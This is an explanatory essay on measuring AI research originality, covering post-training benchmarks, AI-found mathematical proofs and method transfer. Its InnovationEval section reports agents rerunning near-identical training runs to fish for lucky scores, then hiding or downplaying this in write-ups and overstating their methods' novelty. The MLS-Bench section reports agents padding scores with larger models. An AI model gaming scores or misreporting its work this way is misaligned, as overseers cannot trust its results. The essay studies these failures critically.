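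A better human baseline would give people and agents the same starting recipe, permitted changes and access to earlier work. In the speedrun, human entrants could build on each other's published records for months, while each agent worked for days without those records. Experts would then search for earlier versions of each method, spending the same time on each and not knowing which came from agents. If they found earlier versions of 36 out of 40 agent methods and 34 out of 40 human ones, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the high agent count would not show that agents were less original than people.

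The comparison should also report how much each method improved the result, since a few deep ideas can matter more than dozens of small ones. If people and agents both mostly recombined known techniques, but only people occasionally found something like Muon, their typical entries would look alike. Detecting the rare but important difference would take many more than 40 entries from each side. If one human method in 100 were that important, a sample of 40 would contain none about two thirds of the time.

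## Can agents invent a method they have never seen?

Comparing an agent's method with earlier work can reveal that the method is old, but it can't settle whether the agent is able to work out something new. Another approach is to pick a method that people invented after the model's training data ends, hide it from the agent and give the agent the same starting point. Researchers can then measure how much of the human improvement the agent achieves, by any route:

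share of the human gain = (agent's score − baseline) / (human method's score − baseline)

If the baseline solves 40% of a set of problems, the human method 48% and the agent's method 42%, the agent has achieved 25% of the human gain. The agent doesn't have to find the same method as the humans, and with a better one it could achieve more than 100% of their gain.

This separates invention from recall better than a novelty rating does. A reviewer may fail to recognise an old idea, or may rate a plan as novel partly because it sounds promising. Here the agent can't remember the target, the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the human result proves that an improvement of that size is possible. The agent can still make some progress with older methods it remembers, so researchers have to check where a partial gain came from. But if older methods could match the new one, the new method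 wouldn't have been much of an advance.

### Self-distillation, the method to match

In October 2026, Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which applies this test to the post-training of language models. The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*.

SDPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. A common form of reinforcement learning, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model try each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight programs pass their tests, every token in those two gets a signal of +0.75 and every token in the other six gets −0.25, even if a single character caused the failure.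 If all eight fail, the signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

SDPO makes use of the error message as well:

1. The model attempts a problem several times.
2. The software that checks the answers returns feedback, such as an error message or a failed test. If one attempt succeeded, it serves as a sample solution for the others.
3. The same model receives the problem again, together with the feedback. It doesn't write a new answer, but recalculates how likely each token of its old answer now seems.
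4. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards its predictions with the feedback.

For each token, the signal is:

log( probability with the feedback / probability without it )

In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, a small model is asked to write a function that returns "all numbers from 1 to n". It writes code that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If the model gives the "+ 1" in its code a probability of 0.9 before reading the feedback and 0.05 after, the training signal for that token is log(0.05/0.9), or about −2.9, while a token whose probability stays the same gets zero. The model therefore learns which part of its answer was wrong without a stronger model as a teacher. Hübotter and colleagues prevent training from directly changing the predictions made with feedback, because the model could otherwise learn to ignore the feedback and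 agree with its first answer.

On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. SDPO needed only a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final accuracy. The gain varies a lot between tasks. After five hours of training on chemistry questions, another small model, Olmo3-7B-Instruct, reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with the better of two versions of GRPO. On biology questions, GRPO finished about three points ahead with both models.

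### What the agents achieved

Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics chip) and had to devise and implement ideas, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and a slow method can look better than the baseline after the same number of steps but worse after the same number of hours. Owen and Bye therefore compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. That reduced Sol's share to 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

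When the agents stopped making progress, both began repeating almost identical training runs, which let them pick out a lucky result. Their records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

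The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that had contributed little, and barely acknowledged existing work, even where the agent's reasoning showed it had started from that work. Few of the individual statements were false, but someone who read only the write-ups would have concluded that both agents had succeeded.

### Agents that already knew the method

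Owen and Bye also ran the test on two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO when it presented the method, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented a different change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score.

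Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the agents that knew the method, from memory or from the paper, matched the original result. This complicates the main finding, because an agent that can't get SDPO to work from a full description might also fail with an equally good idea of its own. A low score in the original test could come from a lack of ideas, poor execution or both.

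Comparing the same model with and without the paper would help separate poor execution from not knowing the method. Suppose an agent reached 50% of the human gain with the paper and 15% without it. Of the 85 points missing without the paper, poor execution would account for 50 and not knowing the method for the other 35. If the agent reached only 20% with the paper, its execution would be too poor for the comparison to show much about its ideas.

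Astra's run also shows how quickly a test like this becomes unreliable. If its records had not contained that search, its score could easily have been mistaken for a rediscovery. Researchers need a different target for each generation of models, and they have to check that it is new to those models.

### Trying to beat methods in plain sight

A benchmark doesn't need a secret target if the agent has to improve on the best known methods. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 such tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, including language models, robotics and weather forecasting. Each task comes with the full code of at least three strong human methods. An agent can't win by reproducing one of them, but it might still remember a better method that the researchers left out.

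To count as a method improvement, a change has to be to the part of the system under study, such as the optimizer or the loss function, and it has to work in at least three settings, which may differ in their data, environment or model size. Lyu and colleagues use several rules to keep tuning apart from invention:

- Settings that any method could benefit from, such as the length of training, are locked. Agents may adjust only settings that belong to the method itself, such as an optimizer's learning-rate schedule.
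- The part of the code that agents can edit is just large enough to write every established method in it. Each of those methods must also reproduce its published performance there.
- Where agents can change the model, there is a limit on its size. Without this limit, some agents beat the best human method by submitting a larger model.
- If a task uses a smaller scale than the original research, the known methods must still rank in the same order as they did there.

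On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. Lyu and colleagues combine scores across settings with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that scores 90, 50 and 10 in three settings gets 36, whereas its ordinary average would be 50. The best human methods average 42.6 overall, rather than 50, because one method rarely wins on every measure in every setting.

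Agents could take up to 20 actions, including three tests. The table shows average scores for the first version each agent tested and for the version it finally submitted:

| | First version | Final version | Areas where the final version beat the best human methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 | 2 of 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | 1 of 12 |
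| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 0 of 12 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 | 0 of 12 |

Agents did best in optimization and theory, where Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 and the human methods 41.3. But even with these rules, a high score doesn't prove that an agent invented anything. Experts who examined the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Opus 4.6, which had the highest average, favoured careful tuning over changes to the design. When Lyu and colleagues asked for engineering improvements instead of a new method, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as before, and the weaker models did better.

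The rules may also exclude some real inventions, because an editable section of code just large enough for every established method could be too small for a new kind of method. This restriction probably didn't hold these agents back much, since letting them edit more of the code led to irrelevant changes and lower scores.

All five models date from early 2026 or before. By August, stronger models had raised the benchmark's top scores, but these were still low, according to 新智元's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Model developers had also begun to include a 30-task version in their release announcements, which gives them a reason to train for it, so later gains may be harder to interpret.

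### Changing how a model learns

Lyu and colleagues prevent most tuning in advance. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), released in August by a lab at the company Einsia AI, allows tuning and then sorts the submissions by what the agent changed. 机器之心's *最强AI改进自己仅得0.16分?* (2026), a launch article in Chinese, describes the procedure. An agent gets a real research codebase, one B300 chip and four hours to improve the algorithm, guided by a proxy metric that takes little compute. The benchmark's designers keep only the agent's code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result with a program that the agent has never seen. They run the original code with the same chip, time and data.

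The designers tested 29 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort on each of the ten codebases. A score of 0.1 means the submission did as well as the original algorithm, and 1.0 is the theoretical best. Of the 263 submissions that the designers could classify, 141 changed only how training was run, for example its length or learning rate, and averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by rewriting the loss function, and averaged 0.226.

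The 0.1-point difference may not come from changing the algorithm, because the two groups differ in other ways. Agents on the highest reasoning setting changed how the model learns in 64% of submissions, compared with 8% on the lowest setting, but they also typically ran 16 evaluations instead of four. The average could also depend heavily on one task, training agents over many turns, where several combinations got full marks. If ten of the 122 submissions had scored 1.0, the other 112 would average only about 0.16.

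Even at the highest setting, the overall average was 0.196, about a tenth of the way from the original algorithm to the theoretical best. That standard is demanding, since human researchers rarely reach a theoretical optimum either. The classification doesn't show whether an agent invented its new loss function or remembered it from a paper.

### How far to trust a single target

InnovationEval is the only one of the three benchmarks that hides a known human invention, but so far it has used just one. An agent that could match one in four recent inventions would fail on a randomly chosen one 75% of the time. If an agent failed on ten independently chosen inventions, we could be 95% confident that its success rate was below about 26%. Testing a second model on SDPO adds little evidence, because SDPO may be unusually hard for both models. Owen and Bye plan to repeat their test with other inventions.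 Fable seems to have been more inventive elsewhere. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits it with new ideas in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, where Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule.

Hübotter and colleagues may also have been lucky to try the right idea, but there is some evidence that others could have found it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), posted a month after the SDPO paper, describes a similar method in which a model with feedback teaches the same model without it. A month is probably too short for one project to have grown out of the other. SDPO isn't the best possible method either. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that methods of this type can settle on a worse result than the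 best available, and proposes an alternative. Since any successful method counted, the agents didn't need to have one particular lucky idea. They could still have had an unlucky run, which only repeated attempts by the same model would reveal.

The agents' budget may have been much smaller than the human team's. In the SDPO paper's science experiments, a training run used four GPUs for about six hours, so 3,000 GPU-hours would allow about 125 such runs. That is enough to try a dozen ideas several times each, but leaves little for tuning the best one. The SDPO paper has 11 authors, and its published experiments don't include whatever they tried and discarded. However, both agents used part of their budget on nearly identical reruns, which suggests that they ran short of ideas before computing time.

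Lyu and colleagues' experiments also give some reason to doubt that a larger budget would have been enough. When they let Gemini 3.1 Pro make more attempts or run more rounds of experiments, its scores on the simpler tasks rose but soon levelled off, and its scores on a harder task stayed below that of the best human method. In another experiment, agents could split a fixed amount of computing power among up to 20 tests on language models of different sizes, instead of running two full-sized trials. Four of the five agents did worse this way, apparently because they chose uninformative experiments. Newer models may use a large budget better.

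Published inventions are also the successes among many failed attempts. Suppose 20 teams try to improve post-training, 19 make no progress and one discovers SDPO. An agent that achieves 15% of SDPO's gain does far worse than the successful team but better than the other 19. To find out whether agents are as inventive as typical researchers, someone would have to give human teams the same task and budget, without telling them about SDPO.

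A company that wants to automate its research cares more about matching the winners, since they produce most of the progress. But it could run 20 agents and keep the best result, and Owen and Bye's figures don't show how good the best of 20 would be. The company would also have to identify the best result, and if all 20 write-ups claimed success, as both did here, people would have to check every one.

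## What do AI proofs in mathematics show about originality?

Open problems in mathematics also test whether AI can produce something new, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. They are structured tasks in most respects, since someone has already stated the question and experts or a computer can check the answer. AI solved several famous open problems in 2026, so checkable tasks can lead to more than small refinements.

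Google DeepMind's 2025 system AlphaEvolve was still close to hill-climbing. A language model repeatedly rewrote programs, an automatic scorer rated them, and the system built on the better ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. This kind of search needs a score that can rise gradually. Most proofs have no such score, because a nearly correct argument still doesn't prove the result.

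### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs and a simple square grid gives about 2n. A carefully scaled grid gives more, where C is a constant:

n^(1 + C/log log n)

As n grows, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved this by constructing ever larger arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

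People chose the problem but didn't guide the solution. OpenAI gave a general-purpose model a collection of Erdős's problems, and it produced this proof in a single attempt. Human experts verified the proof. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) names the researcher who ran the model and two others who checked the result. Nine outside mathematicians then published a simplified proof with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

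Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. They belong to one of infinitely many number fields, which are systems that extend the ordinary fractions. The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick another field and use more and more of its numbers. Sawin explains that this gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one picks, so there is no sign that changing the field would help. The model instead kept the numbers within a fixed size limit and moved through a sequence of increasingly complicated fields. Number theorists already knew how to build such sequences.

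Most of the ingredients were therefore old, and the new step was to let the fields grow. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using growing fields, but he found the idea "very scary" because such constructions are hard to control and often fail. The model's reasoning shows that it spent most of its effort trying to refute the conjecture, although most experts thought the conjecture was true. Framing the problem as a search for a counterexample was a small but important decision. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that a suitable group of experts would have found a counterexample if asked to look for one, but nobody had a reason to assemble that group.

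Arul Shankar concluded that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, was more reserved in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, saying the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Both can be right, because the construction was new to the field but didn't rely on a new kind of principle. Thomas Bloom thought the construction had taught mathematicians something about the problem, but it didn't introduce the powerful geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

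Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure such differences. The difficulty of a proof could depend on how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no choices and the remaining work takes t steps, a rough measure is:

difficulty = 2^k + t

The first term is 2^k because an expert without the hints could try every combination of choices. A proof that needs five such choices and 1,000 further steps has a difficulty of 1,032, while one that needs 20 choices has a difficulty of more than a million. Gowers suspects that the unit distance disproof needs few hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample". He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a closely related problem would need many more, because it combined several surprising ideas. He calls this speculation. He also says he would have recommended the AI's result to a top journal without hesitation.

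### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is locally reversible, meaning that no two inputs close to each other give the same output. The conjecture stated that such a map must also be reversible everywhere.

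In July 2026, mathematicians using Claude Fable found a map in three variables that refutes the Jacobian conjecture. The map can be checked with a short calculation. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it isn't reversible. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

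Gowers had said in May that a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. This one is unlikely to have been found that way, as the mathematician Terence Tao shows in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. For a map of this complexity, 1,329 coefficients in the formula for the determinant have to cancel out, but each of the map's three components has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

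Mathematicians later found a simpler explanation, which Tao works through. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic with three different roots can come from three such pairs, depending on which root belongs to the linear factor, so the cubic alone doesn't determine the pair. But someone who knows roughly where the linear factor's root lies can identify that root, provided the quadratic doesn't share it. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not everywhere, as the counterexample requires. The difficulty is restricting multiplication to a three-dimensional set equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Such a set exists, but Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why.

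The idea is elegant and uses elementary objects, so whether a result is a counterexample is a poor guide to its depth. But the explanation came afterwards, and the finished map doesn't show whether the model reasoned this way.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the result in a social media post, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that he credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. This wording does not rule out human guidance along the way. Ramos and colleagues checked the map in Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof. Others had checked it in a similar system, Lean, on the day of the announcement.

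### Hundreds of problems at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so about 9% of the attempts led to a published result. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. People supplied the questions and usually gave no further guidance. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

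According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It supplied a complete proof in Lean for 42%. Other manuscripts relied on ordinary written arguments, which are easier to get wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

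One result concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes. Its nontrivial zeros lie in the strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that they all have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from narrowing slivers at the edges of the strip. The model proved that no zeros in the strip have a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, none have one below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof. This result didn't come from the standard procedure, so it probably took much more computing power than the average result.

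According to Leech and colleagues, the paper proves a new sieve (a way of counting numbers by filtering out the unwanted ones) and describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This might count as recombination by the standard that critics apply to agents' training methods. But the number theorist Frank Calegari called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", meaning the Riemann hypothesis. The number of old parts in a method is a poor measure of how surprising or important their combination is.

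Another manuscript concerns whether an algorithm can always decide if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. The question about fractions had stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using the right kind of formula. The model's 62-page argument avoids such a definition, but it relies on two other new results from the same release.

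### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the full Riemann hypothesis and the generalised hypothesis for a related family called Dirichlet L-functions. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that it came as Lean code and a four-page note, with no paper. A person was more involved than in the unit distance proof. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

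Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after establishing four things:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- The code compiled without errors.
- The theorem that the code proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several independent programs accepted every step of the proof.

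Comparing the statements matters because a computer will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A wrong theorem statement is the mathematical counterpart of a badly chosen metric. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checking program examined all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and intermediate results) on which the theorems depend.

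These checks establish that the hypothesis is true, but they aren't designed to measure originality. To judge originality, mathematicians need an account of the proof they can follow. Rubinstein's 265-page guide of 22 November, a working draft written with the help of several AI models, derives the hypothesis from an inequality about prime powers, but relies on the Lean code to prove the inequality. The guide also lists the published results that the code uses, which will help to separate old ideas from new ones. Three days later, a version of the proof appeared with about 76,000 lines instead of 17 million.

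### Does AI only find counterexamples?

The Jacobian and unit distance results were both counterexamples, but later results don't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding those. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples.

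These shares show that most of AI's successes are not counterexamples. Gowers had expected this in May, when he predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than expected. The shares don't show whether AI succeeds more often when a conjecture is false, because that would require knowing how many false conjectures it tried and failed to refute.

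### Why recombination led further than in the speedrun

In the nanoGPT speedrun, agents also combined known ideas, but Prime Intellect found nothing fundamentally new among their results. The mathematical results suggest that this lack of novelty is more likely due to the contest's narrow rules than to the limits of the models' abilities. A model working on a conjecture can draw on any field it knows, and it gets no credit for slightly improving a failed proof.

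Persistence also helps in mathematics. Bloom notes that AI often succeeds by drawing on vast technical knowledge and pursuing approaches that a person might dismiss. A model can find many of its mistakes in a proof by reasoning, whereas a speedrun agent has to train a network several times to learn whether a small change helped. The comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI's unreleased models didn't take part in the speedrun.

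Even a solution to an open problem can contain ideas that the model remembered. Wood points out that the unit distance manuscript didn't properly cite closely related work. If a person had omitted those citations, mathematicians would assume that the person had found the ideas independently, but they can't assume this about a model that is in some sense familiar with all the earlier literature. Disputes about academic norms resumed in August after OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which included a Lean proof for each result. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), one critic argued that the company should meet the same standards as other researchers, and OpenAI replied that it was.

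### Why a theorem doesn't have to transfer

A theorem holds wherever its premises hold. The three points in the Jacobian counterexample give the same output on any computer. Selecting the successes from 4,000 attempts doesn't make them less true either, whereas luck would inflate the best of 4,000 noisy training scores.

A training method has no such guarantee. Claude Fable 5's best speedrun recipe worked on one data set and one small network. That result doesn't imply that the recipe would beat its rivals on a network a hundred times larger. Someone would have to train the larger network to find out.

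A theorem about a training method is useful only if its assumptions hold in real training. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a method will find the lowest possible loss, provided the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and no other dips. A language model's loss isn't shaped like that, so the theorem would still be true but would guarantee nothing about training the model.

The ideas in a proof may also be hard to reuse. Sawin considered whether the unit distance construction could help with two related problems, the number of different distances between points in a plane and unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both cases. This limits how much the construction contributes to the rest of geometry.

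### What is still open-ended in mathematics

In all four cases, people had already stated the question. Daniel Litt, who helped check the unit distance proof, observes that the best autonomous AI results come from working through long lists of problems. A human mathematician usually picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. In Litt's field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, many people work on long-term programmes, and famous problems usually require new theory rather than a clever argument. He wrote in May that AI had not yet had much effect there, though he didn't expect this to last. The Jacobian counterexample, which is in algebraic geometry, came two months later.

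Solving a problem in such a field is still different from developing its theory. Guth and Katz's proof was valuable partly because mathematicians later used its tools to solve many other problems. Bubeck told The Washington Post (2026) that he tries to solve problems as part of a broader programme, and that models "don't have broader agendas". Tao envisions large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that Willison (2026) quotes. Gowers doubts that people will keep the creative parts for long. He guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

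It will be harder to tell when that has happened, because no verifier can measure how valuable a definition is. Lean can check theorems about whole numbers whose digits add up to 17 as rigorously as theorems about prime numbers, but only the primes support a large and connected body of mathematics. Mathematicians usually learn whether a definition is good by seeing whether others find it useful, which can take years. A fair test would mix definitions proposed by AI and by people, hide their origins, and record which ones mathematicians were still using several years later.

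## What does it mean for a method to transfer?

A method transfers if it keeps its advantage over other methods when the data, model or scale differs from the setting where it was discovered. A good score in the new setting alone doesn't show this, because other methods might score just as well there.

### Gain and transfer ratio

The gain in a setting is the method's score minus the score of a baseline tuned there with equal effort. The transfer ratio compares two gains:

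transfer ratio = gain in the new setting / gain in the home setting

A ratio of 1 means the full gain carried over, and 0 means none of it did. A negative ratio means the method hurts performance in the new setting, and a ratio above 1 means it helps more there than in the original setting.

Suppose an agent finds a way to train a small model to answer science questions, and someone tries the method on a larger model:

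| | Small model (home) | Larger model (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 60% | 78% |
| Method | 66% | 78% |
| Gain | 6 points | 0 points |

The method's score rises by 12 points, but the larger model does just as well without it, so the transfer ratio is 0. This is easy to miss if nobody retunes the baseline. If the baseline's old settings gave only 74% on the larger model, the method would appear to gain four points and have a transfer ratio of 0.67.

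Equal effort is hard to define, because some methods need more tuning than others. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared the optimizer Muon with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, using 23 combinations of settings for each. A single combination picked at random gave an average loss over training that was 13.7% worse than the best of the 23 for Muon, and 7.5% worse for AdamW. With the best of ten random picks, the gaps were only 0.7% and 0.1%. Giving both optimizers the same small number of trials therefore hurts Muon more than AdamW.

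Overestimating a method's gain in its original setting makes it seem to transfer worse than it does. If the true gain is 0.6 points but luck raises the measured gain to 3, and the method gains 0.6 points again in a new setting, the ratio of the new gain to the original is 0.2, even though the true gain is the same in both settings. Retesting the method in the original setting first avoids this.

The ratio also depends on the unit used to measure the gain. If a method cuts the error rate from 50% to 40% where it was developed and from 10% to 8% elsewhere, its gain falls from ten points to two, but it removes a fifth of the errors in both settings. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) examines the same problem in clinical trials.

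For training methods, researchers often report a speedup, which is the data or computing power the baseline needs to reach a given loss, divided by what the method needs. A speedup of 1 means no gain, so a method whose speedup falls from 1.4 to 1.2 has a transfer ratio of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. A small difference in loss can change the speedup a lot. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that if loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 2%/0.05, or 40%, in computing power. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore hide a real speedup or create a false one.

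Social scientists call a related property external validity, and *External Validity* (2015) quotes two definitions of it. Charles Manski's concerns whether people in a real programme would have the same outcomes as those in the experiment, which is like comparing raw scores. Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley's concerns where else the effect would hold, which is like comparing gains. They also list measurements among the things that can vary. This matters for language models because a change can look nearly harmless on one measure and very harmful on another. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), one change to how a model distributes its attention over a text raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 16 percentage points.

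### From new seeds to a production system

A new setting can have new seeds, new examples of the same kind, a new data set, a new domain, another model family, or a larger model and longer training, roughly in order of distance from the home setting. The farthest setting is a production system that already contains other improvements.

If a gain disappears with new seeds or new examples, it was probably due to luck or overfitting. Muon's gain over AdamW persisted. Akhtar and colleagues trained two small language models and two small image classifiers with both optimizers, using five seeds for each model, and looked at the final test data only after fixing every choice. Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 pairs.

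A method that helps on one data set may not help on another with different statistics. In an exploratory experiment with three seeds, a modified version of Muon improved the language models and the classifier trained on equal numbers of images per class. But it raised the test loss by 11.7% on a version of the same image collection in which the rarest classes had about a hundredth as many examples as the most common.

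In a new domain, a method's gain may be too small to justify the extra computation. In tests by Akhtar and colleagues with equal data, the optimizer Muon lowered the average loss over training by 17–22% on images but only 3–4% on language. It also processed data at less than half AdamW's speed, because its updates require more computation. With equal training time, Muon was about 20% better on images, but AdamW was 3–7% better on language. The tests used basic code on a single chip, and faster code could change the result for language.

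A method that works on one model family may not suit every part of another. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained models that combine ordinary transformer layers with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text. Training went better when AdamW handled some of the Mamba weights and Muon handled the large matrices. In diffusion transformers, which generate images, Muon's advantage per step lasted from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time (*Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*, 2026).

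An instability that a smaller model recovers from can make training fail in a larger one. The optimizer SOAP adapts its updates to patterns in recent gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter. The reference version re-estimates these patterns only occasionally, and leaves out the current gradient when it does. In Khona and colleagues' experiments, this made the loss oscillate in a model with 621 million parameters, which eventually recovered, but training broke down in a model with 8 billion. Re-estimating the patterns at every step, with the current gradient included, fixed the problem.

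Larger models often train with bigger batches, and batch size can also change which optimizer works best. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) retuned each optimizer separately at four batch sizes. A variant of SOAP had the lowest loss at the smallest batch size, but at the largest, which was about 16 times bigger, a variant of the older optimizer Shampoo did.

Some gains grow with scale instead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A test on small models alone would have greatly underestimated the transformer's advantage at larger scale.

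A method may add little to a production system if another improvement has already solved the same problem. For example, a method that prevents unstable training adds little if the system is already stable. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from several improvements and predicted a 21.7-fold saving in computing power compared with an LSTM, but the saving was only 7.9-fold when the improvements were combined. A method may also need extra engineering work before it can be used in production. The Muon optimizer needs whole matrices, while large training systems usually split them across chips, so Khona and colleagues had to build a different way of dividing the work. NVIDIA reports that developers of large models have nevertheless adopted Muon, including for GLM-5.

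### Artefact, method and idea

People can transfer a finished artefact, such as trained weights or a fixed configuration, to a new setting. They can also transfer the method and retune its settings, or transfer only the underlying idea and implement it again. For the optimizer Muon, the artefact could be a recipe with a learning rate of 0.01, the method is Muon with a learning rate retuned for the new model, and the idea is to treat each layer's update as a matrix, which the optimizer SOAP also does.

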